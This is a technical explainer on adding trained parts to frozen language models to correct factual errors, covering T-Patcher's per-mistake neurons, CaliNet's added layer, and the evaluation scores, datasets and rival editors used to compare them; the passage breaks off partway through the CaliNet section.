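# T-Patcher, CaliNet and GRACE: correcting a language model's mistakes by adding parts to a frozen model

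## How a deployed language model is corrected, and how a correction is scored

Model editing techniques are meant to change a trained language model's outputs on a few chosen inputs without changing the rest of its behaviour. They usually target a factual mistake or a fact that has changed since the model learned it. Some methods change part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, while others freeze the weights and add new parts. T-Patcher, CaliNet and GRACE, which date from 2022 and 2023, all add parts. T-Patcher trains one extra neuron for each mistake, CaliNet trains a small added layer on many facts together, and GRACE keeps a codebook of stored activations (internal vectors the model computes as it processes an input), each paired with a replacement.

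In a typical case from 2025, journalists at European public broadcasters asked AI assistants "Who is the Pope?" ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all answered Francis, although he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him (RTHK, *AI not a reliable source of news, study finds*, 2025). The question was part of a study in which 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, including outdated information (European Broadcasting Union, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The National Catholic Register found that on 31 October 2025 Claude and DeepSeek still said that no Pope Leo XIV existed.

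The simplest repair is a lookup table in front of the model. If the input is exactly "Who is the Pope?", the table returns "Leo XIV". *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced T-Patcher, notes that companies often do this, but that the lookup fails if the wording changes even slightly. For example, a user who types "Who's the pope right now?" still gets the model's outdated answer, "Francis".

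Retraining the model on corrected data would cover the rewordings, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) cites LLaMA, Meta's openly released model, whose training took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost over $2.4 million. Developers don't repeat that to correct a single fact, such as who the pope is.

The remaining option is fine-tuning, which continues the training for a few steps on the corrected example alone. It takes little compute and the model nearly always learns the new answer, but its other answers tend to change too. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, measured this on a small fact-checker and a small question-answerer. When they fine-tuned all layers, only 87% of the fact-checker's other predictions and 68% of the question-answerer's stayed the same. When they fine-tuned only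 the first layer, 99% of the fact-checker's other predictions stayed the same, but it gave the corrected answer for only 42% of rephrasings.

Fine-tuning does more damage when it is repeated. Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned a small question-answering model on 1,000 of its own errors, one after another, and its F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the right answer) on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.56. Periodically retraining the model on all the earlier corrections made it retain them almost perfectly, but lowered its score on the original questions to 0.27.

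### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

T-Patcher and CaliNet both rely on a particular way of reading one component of the transformer, the architecture behind these models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Within each block an attention layer moves information between token positions (a token is a word or part of one), and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, through an inner layer of neurons. Leaving out a constant vector that most versions add at the end, the feed-forward layer computes

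output = Act(qK + b)V

Here q is the query, the vector of d numbers that reaches the layer at one token position. The matrix K has one column per neuron, the neuron's key. The vector b holds one bias per neuron, V has one row per neuron, the neuron's value, and Act is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Written neuron by neuron, the same thing is a sum:

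output = Σᵢ Act(q·kᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron takes the dot product of the query with its key, adds its bias, and applies Act. It then contributes its value, scaled by the result. So the key determines whether and how strongly the neuron responds, and the value determines what it adds. The dot product also grows with the length of the query vector, so a query can match a key strongly without being close to it.

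The idea that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Geva and colleagues credited earlier work with noticing the algebraic similarity, and studied what the memories contain. They sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the text for every sampled key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while patterns in the higher layers more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

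The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether its top word was the one that followed the text that most activated the key. In the upper layers this happened for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in a layer at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a trained model keeps one fact in one neuron. A neuron can still be added for one fact, because that requires only the sum above, which is plain algebra. Researchers still write the sum the same way, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

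A toy layer makes the point concrete. Let all vectors have two numbers, let Act be ReLU, and start with two neurons that have no bias:

- neuron 1 has key (1, 0) and value (3, 1);
- neuron 2 has key (0, −1) and value (−1, 4).

The query (1, 2) gives neuron 1 an activation of 1. Neuron 2 gets −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is (3, 1). Suppose this output leads to "Francis", but the right answer needs (3, 6). We can correct this by adding a third neuron with key (0, 1), bias −1 and value (0, 5). On the same query, its activation is 2 − 1 = 1, so the output becomes (3, 1) + (0, 5) = (3, 6).

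For an unrelated query, (2, 0.5), the old layer outputs (6, 2). The new neuron computes 0.5 − 1, which is negative, so it adds nothing and the output is still (6, 2). A query near the first one, say (1, 1.5), activates the new neuron at half strength and moves the output from (3, 1) to (3, 3.5), which may or may not be enough to change the answer.

Huang and colleagues derive the general rule: new output = old output + aₚvₚ, where aₚ is the added neuron's activation and vₚ its value. The layer's original neurons compute exactly what they did before. Side effects can only come from the new neuron activating on inputs where it shouldn't, so its key and bias matter a great deal. GRACE also uses keys and values, but when a key matches, its value replaces the layer's output.

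### Four scores for one correction

An edit might have the input "Who is the Pope?" and the desired output "Leo XIV". Four scores measure how well a method has handled this edit and any others in the test.

Reliability is the share of edits for which the corrected model gives the wanted output. For this one edit, it is 1 if the model now answers "Leo XIV" to that exact question and 0 otherwise. Because reliability tests only the exact questions that were edited, a lookup table of those questions and their wanted answers would get a perfect score.

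Generalisation is the share of rephrasings, such as "Who's the pope right now?" or "Name the current head of the Catholic Church", that also get the wanted output. The lookup table scores zero on this measure. Generalisation does not cover consequences of the new fact, such as the answer to "Which country does the Pope come from?" Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a separate score for those, called portability, in *Editing Large Language Models*.

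Locality is how much a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs stays the same after an edit. "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" is an easy test. "Who was Pope in 2015?" is harder because its wording and subject are close to the edit, but the right answer is still Francis. Papers compute locality in different ways. Yao and colleagues count the share of outputs that are identical before and after editing, so an unchanged wrong answer raises the score. Huang and colleagues divide the model's accuracy after editing by its accuracy before, so a model that loses one right answer and gains another scores the same as one that didn't change. De Cao and colleagues argue for comparing the predictions themselves, since a company may already have tested and analysed its model's behaviour.

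Edit retention is the share of earlier edits that still hold after all later ones. If the model answers "Leo XIV" on Monday and, 500 corrections later, answers "Francis" again, the edit was reliable but was not retained. Such losses are common. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a fact-checking model on one mistake at a time, every correction worked at first, but only 59% still held at the end. The task had two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right.

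Retention only has meaning under sequential editing, where edits accumulate on the same model. Huang and colleagues define this as running a model on a stream of inputs and editing it only when its current version makes a mistake. Two methods given the same stream can therefore make different numbers of edits. In a court-document test by Hartvigsen and colleagues, the number ranged from 381 to 780. Batch editing makes many edits in one training run, which suits a backlog of known errors better than a stream of complaints. Many published scores involve neither sequential nor batch editing. As Yao and colleagues explain, the default procedure is to make one edit, test it, and roll the model back before the next, and a method can do very well at this but still fail badly after a hundred edits in a row.

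### The rival methods

Later comparisons set the three methods against fine-tuning, often restricted to one layer, and against five other editors.

KE (KnowledgeEditor), from De Cao and colleagues, trains a second network that takes in the requested correction and predicts a change to the model's weights. MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), trains small networks to turn the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one. Both methods must be trained on example edits before they can be used.

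ROME, introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), calculates a weight change directly instead of training an editor. It treats the second matrix of one middle feed-forward layer as a memory and solves an equation for the change that makes one new key return one new value while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends the calculation to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as a representative of this type of method, with one adjustable number that sets how strongly the old associations are weighted against the new.

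*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which keeps the original model frozen, as the three methods here do, but puts its additions outside the model. SERAC stores the edits in a list and uses a trained classifier to estimate the probability that a new input falls under one of them. If the probability is at least 0.5, a separate model answers using the input and the stored edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

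### The datasets, and why their locality scores do not compare

Most of the tests use one of three datasets. FEVER is a collection of factual claims to be classified as true or false. De Cao et al. turned it into an editing test by using the opposite of the model's verdict as the correction. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) consists of short factual questions, and De Cao et al. chose it because it includes rephrasings written by people. Their corrections on zsRE were the model's own lower-ranked answers, which are easy targets because the model already gave them a fairly high probability. Huang et al. and Hartvigsen et al. use real mistakes paired with the right answers, which is closer to what a company would face.

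Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder. Each of its 21,919 records specifies an edit that should make the model produce a false statement it initially assigns a low probability, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their scoring is more lenient in one respect, because an edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

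The datasets differ most in how they test locality. Evaluations with zsRE usually draw the unrelated inputs from another dataset, Natural Questions, though Huang and colleagues use zsRE's own held-out questions. With Natural Questions, an evaluator might correct a fact about a submarine and then check a question about a mountain. CounterFact checks closely related facts, using other subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay true, such as other landmarks in Seattle. Damage from an edit is much more likely to show up in these related facts. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to edit GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, to place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine, the edited model also placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine.

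Their results for that model depend heavily on the choice of test. Their own zsRE test measures accuracy on one unrelated fact per edit.

| Editor applied to GPT-2 XL | zsRE: accuracy on an unrelated fact | CounterFact: related facts where the true answer still beats the new one |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.2% | 78.1% |
| fine-tuning, one layer | 23.2% | 40.4% |
| KE | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 24.1% | 37.9% |
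| ROME | 24.2% | 75.4% |

On zsRE, all four editors have locality scores within about a point of the unedited model's. On CounterFact, three of them corrupt roughly half or more of the related facts that the model had right. Meng and colleagues concluded that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage. The scales also differ, as even the unedited model scores only 78.1% on CounterFact. Locality scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable, and a high score on zsRE is weak evidence that a method leaves related facts unchanged.

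## T-Patcher: one trained neuron for each mistake

The new neuron in the toy layer had a key, a bias and a value chosen by hand to correct one wrong output. T-Patcher finds these numbers by training. Huang and colleagues add a neuron, which they call a patch, to the model's last feed-forward layer and train it on a single mistake while every original weight stays frozen. Correcting the mistake is easier than making sure the patch contributes nothing on practically every other input, because a developer can only train against a sample of those inputs.

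### One edit, step by step

The simpler of the two test models is BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on FEVER's claims. BERT processes each claim with a marker token in front of it. After the last layer, a small classifier takes the vector at that marker and turns it into the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the label comes out wrong. The edit then goes like this:

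1. Run the claim through the model and record qₑ, the query that reaches the last feed-forward layer at the marker's position.
2. Add a neuron to that layer, with key kₚ, bias bₚ and value vₚ. For any query q the layer's output becomes FFN(q) + aₚvₚ, where FFN(q) is the old output and aₚ = Act(q·kₚ + bₚ).
3. Train kₚ, bₚ and vₚ, and nothing else. A query in BERT-base has 768 numbers, so the patch has 768 + 1 + 768 = 1,537.
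4. Freeze the patch. The next mistake gets its own patch, and trains with all the earlier ones in place.

A model that generates text can make several mistakes in one answer. The second test model, BART-base (139 million parameters), answers zsRE's questions in a few tokens. To count its mistakes, the editor feeds it the target answer one token at a time (teacher forcing) and checks at each step whether the model's first choice is the next target token. Suppose the target answer is "Leo XIV", in two tokens. Given only the question, the model's first choice is "Francis", which is one mistake. Given the question and "Leo", it might choose "XIII", the number of an earlier pope, which is a second mistake.

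Each wrong token comes from exactly one query at the last feed-forward layer, because that layer handles every position separately and no attention layer follows it. Each wrong token therefore gets its own patch, up to five per edit, and the patches for one answer are trained together. But when the edited model answers a user, it continues from its own tokens rather than the correct ones, so the patch for "XIV" is of little use if the patch for "Leo" hasn't fired first.

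The starting values matter because a patch that never responds to its own mistake can't fix it. The key starts as qₑ/|qₑ|², the query divided by its squared length, so its dot product with qₑ is exactly 1. The value starts as a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1, each multiplied by five so that the vector outweighs the layer's existing values. Huang and colleagues then train on a batch of eight copies of the mistake using Adam, a standard optimiser, with an initial learning rate of 0.01, a thousand times the rate they use when fine-tuning the whole model. They can use such a high rate because even a badly trained patch leaves the original weights unchanged.

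### What the training minimises

Write s(q) = q·kₚ + bₚ for the patch's pre-activation, the number that goes into Act. Training adjusts the patch to minimise

total loss = lₑ + lₐ + 10(lₘ₁ + lₘ₂)

The factor of 10, like the implicit factor of 1 on lₐ, is chosen to keep the terms roughly the same size.

The task loss lₑ is the usual negative natural logarithm of the probability that the patched model gives to the target token or label. A probability of 0.1% gives a loss of 6.9, and a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.1.

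The activation loss keeps the patch responsive to its own mistake:

lₐ = exp(−qₑ·kₚ − bₚ) = exp(−s(qₑ))

The activation loss is needed even though the task loss can't fall unless the patch responds. If Act is ReLU and s(qₑ) drops below zero during training, the patch contributes nothing. Small changes to its key, bias or value then don't affect the output, so the task loss has zero gradient and can't update the patch. The activation loss depends directly on the pre-activation, so its gradient is never zero. For an answer with several patches, the activation loss is the average over the patches, each with its own query.

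The other two terms are the memory losses. For these the editor keeps a memory of queries that the same layer received on 40,000 other training examples. It needs only the vectors, not the text, and they never go out of date, because nothing below the patched layer changes. With qᵢ standing for any stored query, the losses are

lₘ₁ = average of the 1,000 largest values of exp(s(qᵢ) − β)

lₘ₂ = average of the 1,000 largest values of exp(s(qᵢ) − s(qₑ) − γ)

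The first is high when the patch responds strongly to stored queries, and the second is high when that response is strong compared with its response to its own mistake. Using only the 1,000 largest values focuses training on the stored queries most likely to activate the patch. Averaging over all the stored queries would dilute the effect of the few troublesome ones with thousands of harmless ones.

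### The thresholds are really weights

β and γ look like limits. On a natural reading, the pre-activation on a stored query should stay below β, and it should also stay below the edit's own pre-activation by a margin of γ. The formulas don't enforce either limit, because of a basic property of the exponential:

exp(s(qᵢ) − β) = exp(−β) × exp(s(qᵢ))

Subtracting β multiplies every term by the same constant, exp(−β). The ranking of the stored queries doesn't change, so the same 1,000 go into the average, and the whole loss is exp(−β) times what it would be with β = 0. Setting β to 2 therefore cuts the weight of that loss from 10 to 1.35, but it doesn't make the loss tolerate pre-activations up to 2. A hinge loss, max(0, s(qᵢ) − β), would do that, because it is zero below β and rises above it. The exponential loss keeps pushing pre-activations down however low they are, though more and more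 gently.

The same goes for γ, whose printed sign looks like a slip. Huang and colleagues explain in their appendix that a patch's activation should be smaller on every stored query than on the query of its own edit. A margin of γ would require s(qᵢ) ≤ s(qₑ) − γ, which puts +γ in the exponent. The appendix has −γ, which for a positive γ would allow the activation on a stored query to exceed the activation on the edit's query by γ. A negative γ would fix the formula, but the appendix's list of settings gives no value for it. The sign hardly matters for the training, because it only changes whether lₘ₂ is multiplied by a constant below 1 or above 1.

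The second memory loss also turns out to contain nothing that isn't in the other two. For a single patch, s(qₑ) is the same number in every term, so it comes out of the average as well:

lₘ₂ = exp(β − γ) × lₐ × lₘ₁

The second memory loss, lₘ₂, is the activation loss times the first memory loss, up to a constant. It is still useful because it doesn't depend on the bias. Raising or lowering bₚ shifts s(qᵢ) and s(qₑ) by the same amount, which leaves lₘ₂ unchanged, so lₘ₂ can only be reduced by changing the key so that the two pre-activations move apart.

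### The losses on a small example

In this example, the query for the mistake has two numbers, qₑ = (3, 4). Its squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, so the key starts at (3/25, 4/25) = (0.12, 0.16). With a bias of 0, the pre-activation on the mistake is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as intended. The memory holds one unrelated query, (4, −3), whose pre-activation is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The table sets β and γ to 0 and leaves out the task loss.

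| Key | Bias | s on the mistake | s on the unrelated query | lₐ | lₘ₁ | lₘ₂ | lₐ + 10(lₘ₁ + lₘ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 14.05 |
| (0.12, 0.16) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 10.35 |
| (0.12, 0.16) | −2 | −1 | −2 | 2.718 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 7.75 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | −6 | 4 | −6 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |

Lowering the bias to −0.5 raises the activation loss and lowers the first memory loss, and the total falls because the memory loss has ten times the weight. At a bias of −2 the total falls further, but the pre-activation on the mistake itself is now negative, so a ReLU patch would be off for the input it was added to correct. These three losses alone can't prevent that, at least with the key held fixed, but the task loss can. If the uncorrected model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1%, switching the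 patch off adds 6.9 to the total, which then exceeds the second row's total with a successful correction.

The last row shows the better solution. A key ten times as long in the same direction gives 10 on the mistake and still 0 on the unrelated query, so a bias of −6 makes their pre-activations 4 and −6. All three losses drop to almost zero. This works so well because the two queries are at right angles. A stored query of (6, 8), which points the same way as the mistake and is twice as long, would get a higher pre-activation than the mistake however long the key is.

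BERT and BART use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU is a smooth function that stays slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs. In the second row, the unrelated query has a pre-activation of −0.5, for which GELU gives about −0.15, compared with 0.35 on the mistake. The patch would therefore still add its value to the unrelated query, at nearly half strength and with the sign reversed. At −6 the effect is negligible. With GELU, then, the memory losses have to push the pre-activation for unrelated queries well below zero.

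They usually do, but the losses don't rule out a false activation. Say 999 of the top 1,000 stored queries are at −6 and one is at 2, high enough to fire the patch. That one query adds about 0.07 to the total loss, roughly the amount the loss would fall if the probability of the wanted answer rose from 93% to 100%. Training could easily leave such a false activation in place. A stored query at 10 would add over 200. Because the penalty is exponential, large false activations add a lot to the loss, while small or rare ones add little. Inputs that resemble nothing in the memory add nothing to the loss during training, however the patch affects them later.

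The measured activations suggest that a patch stays nearly inactive on inputs like those in the memory. On zsRE, the average size of a patch's activation was 6.78 on its own mistake, 0.00 on mistakes from earlier edits and 0.10 on mistakes drawn at random from the test set. On FEVER, the corresponding averages were 10.25, 0.00 and 0.05.

### The test on short streams

Huang and colleagues set aside about 10,500 FEVER claims and 5,300 zsRE questions for editing and split each set at random into 20 streams. BERT-base got 88.3% of the claims right and BART-base got 47.9% of the questions right, so each FEVER stream contained about 63 mistakes and each zsRE stream about 139. They edited the model sequentially within each stream, starting each time from the original model.

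The last two of the five scores are locality ratios, which divide accuracy after the whole stream by accuracy before it. Training-set retention uses 10,000 training examples, and test-set retention uses held-out data. Two of the fine-tuning baselines have a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities on remembered examples have moved from their old values. The SERAC baseline is simplified to return the stored answer directly, because BART-base was poor at reproducing a stored answer when it served as SERAC's second model.

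In each cell, the first number is for FEVER and the second for zsRE.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalisation | Edit retention | Training-set retention | Test-set retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.893 / 0.914 | 0.946 / 0.924 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.43 | 0.968 / 0.865 | 0.994 / 0.910 |
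| Last layer, with KL penalty | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.28 | 0.968 / 0.923 | 0.998 / 0.933 |
| All layers, with KL penalty | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.998 / 0.889 | 1.011 / 0.925 |
| KE | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.486 / 0.000 | 0.650 / 0.000 |
| MEND | 0.04 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.37 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.349 / 0.000 | 0.652 / 0.000 |
| SERAC variant | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.904 / 0.906 | 0.916 / 0.901 |
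| T-Patcher | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.999 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 0.996 |

All four versions of fine-tuning lost many of their corrections later in the stream. The KL penalty made this worse, even though it mostly protected accuracy on other inputs. On FEVER, with all layers trained, adding the penalty lowered edit retention from 0.83 to 0.49.

After a stream of edits, KE and MEND left a model that answered almost no zsRE questions correctly, and one whose accuracy on FEVER test claims was about 50%, no better than chance. Their editing networks learn to predict changes to the original weights, and after a few edits the weights are so different that the predicted changes no longer fit. Huang and colleagues tried retraining the networks after every edit, but this took hours each time. These results are a good reason not to use KE or MEND on a stream of edits. They are little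 evidence against using them for single edits, which they were built for, since both made valid corrections in the first few steps.

The SERAC variant also retains nearly all its edits, and it covers 89% and 90% of rephrasings on the two datasets, compared with T-Patcher's 82% on both. But its locality is worse, and the model loses 8 to 10% of its accuracy. Because the original model is frozen, that loss can only come from SERAC's classifier matching unrelated inputs to stored edits. T-Patcher's neurons activate less readily, so it misses some rephrasings but avoids many false matches. Which method is better depends on what the model is for, but with 139 corrections and thousands of other questions, most companies would probably prefer T-Patcher.

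T-Patcher's results were also consistent across the 20 streams. The standard deviation of its edit retention on zsRE was 0.009, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 for the four kinds of fine-tuning.

The retention scores of 0.996 and above may overstate how well T-Patcher preserves the model's other behavior. The training-set retention test and the memory use different examples from the same training data, so the test checks the kind of input for which the memory losses had already pushed the new neuron's pre-activation below zero. The test-set score doesn't register a change from one wrong answer to another, and BART-base answered only 23.1% of the zsRE test questions correctly before any editing, so such changes could go undetected on the other 77%. Neither test specifically checks closely related facts, as CounterFact does.

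The generalisation score on FEVER also needs careful reading, because there are only two possible labels and some rephrasings will get the wanted one whether or not the patch fires. The 82% on zsRE is more informative because the model has to produce a specific answer.

Both models were small even in 2023. T-Patcher still runs on current architectures, but less reliably. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a reliability of 89% on zsRE with Qwen3-8B, an open model nearly sixty times the size of BART-base. Longer streams of edits are also harder, although edit retention was still 0.97 after a single run of 2,308 zsRE edits.

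### Removing the memory losses

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the training loss removed or replaced. Again, the first number is for FEVER and the second is for zsRE.

| Version of T-Patcher | Reliability | Generalisation | Edit retention | Training-set retention | Test-set retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.999 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
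| Without lₘ₂ | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.994 / 0.991 | 0.992 / 0.984 |
| KL penalty instead of memory losses | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.49 | 0.996 / 0.481 | 0.998 / 0.710 |
| Without either memory loss | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.737 / 0.069 | 0.844 / 0.154 |

Without the memory losses, a patch still fixes its own mistake almost every time, but it damages the model's other answers. On zsRE, edit retention falls from 0.99 to 0.21 and training-set retention from 0.997 to 0.069. The original model got 56.6% of those training questions right, so a ratio of 0.069 means an accuracy of about 4%. The original weights are intact, but the patches fire on unrelated queries. Later patches also fire on earlier mistakes and undo those corrections.

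Generalisation is highest, at 0.94, for the version that does the most damage, because a patch that responds to nearly everything also responds to rephrasings. Adding the memory losses makes the model usable but lowers generalisation to 0.82. A high generalisation score therefore means little without a locality score.

Removing only lₘ₂ does much less harm, which is consistent with it being the product of the other two losses. Reliability and edit retention suffer most, with reliability falling from 1.00 to 0.95. One possible explanation appears in the third row of the worked example, where lowering the bias reduced the total loss but switched the patch off on the mistake it was trained to fix. Removing lₘ₂ weakens the push to separate the two pre-activations by changing the key, so training relies more on changing the bias.

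The KL version replaces the penalty on the patch's response with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. On FEVER it did nearly as well as the memory losses, but on zsRE it missed 6% of the edits and still lost half of the model's accuracy on the training questions. Huang and colleagues found that the KL penalty tends to deactivate patches, since a patch that does nothing changes no predictions. On zsRE, a KL-trained patch had an average activation of only 1.12 on its own mistake, compared with 6.78 for a normal patch.

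The computing resources that the KL penalty needs may also be part of the problem. To compute it, the editor must run actual examples through both the old and the patched model, and GPU memory limits how many it can use at a time. The memory losses need only one dot product per stored query, and a query from BERT-base takes up about three kilobytes, so a single training batch can contain hundreds of thousands of them.

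### The size of the memory and the choice of layer

The memory can be smaller than 40,000 examples. When Huang and colleagues cut it in steps to 5,000 on zsRE, reliability and the retention scores dropped slightly and generalisation rose slightly, a much milder form of the same trade-off as before. Training against a smaller memory is also faster. On a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, cutting the memory from 40,000 examples to 10,000 shortened one edit from 7.1 to 4.7 seconds on FEVER and from 18.9 to 12.4 seconds on zsRE.

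In the main test, the memory also changed during editing so that new patches could train against the queries of earlier edits. Keeping it fixed lowered edit retention on zsRE from 0.99 to 0.97 and made no real difference on FEVER. This training helps protect earlier edits from new patches, but nothing stops an old patch, which is already frozen, from firing on a later mistake. If it does, the new patch has to produce the right answer with the old patch's contribution included.

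T-Patcher patches the last layer partly for a practical reason. The layers below it are frozen, so the editor can compute their output once for a given mistake and reuse it at every training step. The choice of layer also affects whether an edit works. Huang and colleagues tried the patch in each of the six blocks that BART-base uses to generate answers. In the two lowest blocks, it couldn't make effective edits. Generalisation rose from 0.74 in the third block to 0.81 in the last, while the other scores changed less.

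They suggest that a patch in a low block is hard to train because it affects every token in the sequence. Whatever it adds at one position spreads to others through the attention layers above. A patch in the last block changes only the token at its own position. The rise in generalisation fits Geva and colleagues' finding that keys in higher layers respond more to meaning. Two phrasings of a question should therefore produce more similar queries near the top.

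Adding neurons only to the last layer may not be essential, however. In *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024) added the same kind of key-value pairs to the last four layers of MiniGPT-4, a model that answers questions about images and captions them. Without the rest of their method, these pairs scored within two points of T-Patcher on every measure of reliability, generalisation and locality.

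## CaliNet: a small added layer trained on many facts at once

T-Patcher adds a neuron each time someone finds a mistake, whereas CaliNet suits a developer who has a long list of facts and wants to correct all the ones the model gets wrong at once. In *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022) first score each fact to find the ones the model seems not to know. They then train one small extra layer on all the corrections, keeping the original weights frozen. They tested this on T5-base and T5-large, Google models with 220 million and 770 million parameters.

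### Finding the false facts

The facts come from T-REx, a collection of statements matched to Wikipedia text. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Obama", "born in" and "Hawaii". To test a model on a fact, researchers usually hide the object and check whether the model's top prediction is the right word.

Dong and colleagues found two problems with this test. First, some questions have several right answers. For "Germany shares border with ___", the model's top three choices were France, Russia and Austria, so by this test the model wouldn't know that Germany borders the Czech Republic. Second, a word can rank first only because it often appears near the subject. The model's first choice for the religion that the philosopher Adi Shankara "is affiliated with" was Hindu, which is right, but Hindu was also its first choice for the religion he "is against".

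Their alternative is a contrastive score. It compares the probability of the right object after the true relation with its average probability after false ones:

score = (P(o | s, r) + α) / (mean of P(o | s, r′) + α)

Here s is the subject, r the true relation, o the right object and r′ a false relation. The constant α keeps the ratio from becoming very large when the denominator is close to zero. Dong and colleagues wrote three false relations by hand for each true one, and they count a fact as false if its score is below 1. α doesn't affect which facts fall below that threshold, because adding the same positive number to the numerator and denominator never moves a fraction across 1.

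In the paper's example, the model gives "Hawaii" a probability of 0.09 after "Obama was born in". After prompts about where he died, worked or got married, the probabilities of "Hawaii" are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, which average 0.0133. With α at 0, the score is 0.09 / 0.0133 = 6.75, so the fact passes.

The fact about Adi Shankara's religion fails with a score of 0.98. "Hindu" would get that score if, for example, its probability were 0.49 after the true relation and averaged 0.50 after the false ones. The model would then give the word no higher a probability in a true sentence than in a false one, which is a fair reason to doubt that it has learned the fact. But the model had already answered the original question correctly, so a developer who edits every fact that fails will edit some that the model already gets right.

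The score can also be too high, as in an example Dong and colleagues give about native languages. The true prompt is "The native language of [X] is [Y]", and the three false ones state that X cannot speak Y, has learned Y, or is teaching Y. Across 1,000 facts the average score was 13.92, which they call an overestimate. The last two false prompts are too loose, because people learn and teach many things. Any one language therefore gets a low probability after those words, which shrinks the denominator. ("Has learned" isn't even false, since a native speaker of German has learned German.) Suppose a model wrongly believes that a German speaker's native language is French and gives "German" only 5% after the true prompt. If "German" averages 0.4% after the false prompts, the score is 12.5 and the mistake goes undetected.

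A follow-up by the same first author no longer relies on a few hand-written prompts. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, define a score called KaRR:

KaRR = √( P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) )

The first ratio compares the object's probability with its average when the subject stays the same and the relation varies. The second keeps the relation and varies the subject. For the fact that Shakespeare was a playwright, the comparison prompts include "Shakespeare married a" and "Thomas Edison worked as a". KaRR also adds up the probabilities of different names for the same thing, such as "playwright" and "dramatist". Its agreement with human assessments was 0.43 on Kendall's tau, compared with 0.17 for the first-choice test. On this scale, 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. KaRR is therefore better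 than that test, but still a rough guide to which facts need correcting. The comparison didn't include the score that CaliNet uses.

### A narrow layer beside the frozen one

For CaliNet itself, Dong and colleagues add a second feed-forward layer next to an existing one and sum the two outputs:

new output = FFN(H) + GELU(HK′ᵀ)V′

H holds one query per row, and K′ and V′ hold one key and one value per row. Each key-value pair is a memory slot. A slot has the same form as a T-Patcher patch, but without the bias. The important differences are the number of slots and how they are trained. Dong and colleagues use 64 slots for 100 facts and 256 slots for 1,000, alongside an original T5-base layer with 3,072 neurons.

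T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time. CaliNet normally sits beside the last feed-forward layer of the decoder. When Dong and colleagues tried each of T5-base's 12 decoder layers, the later layers gave more accurate corrections, and the last two did about equally well. They think other information in the model interferes less with a correction made later. T-Patcher also did better in later blocks.

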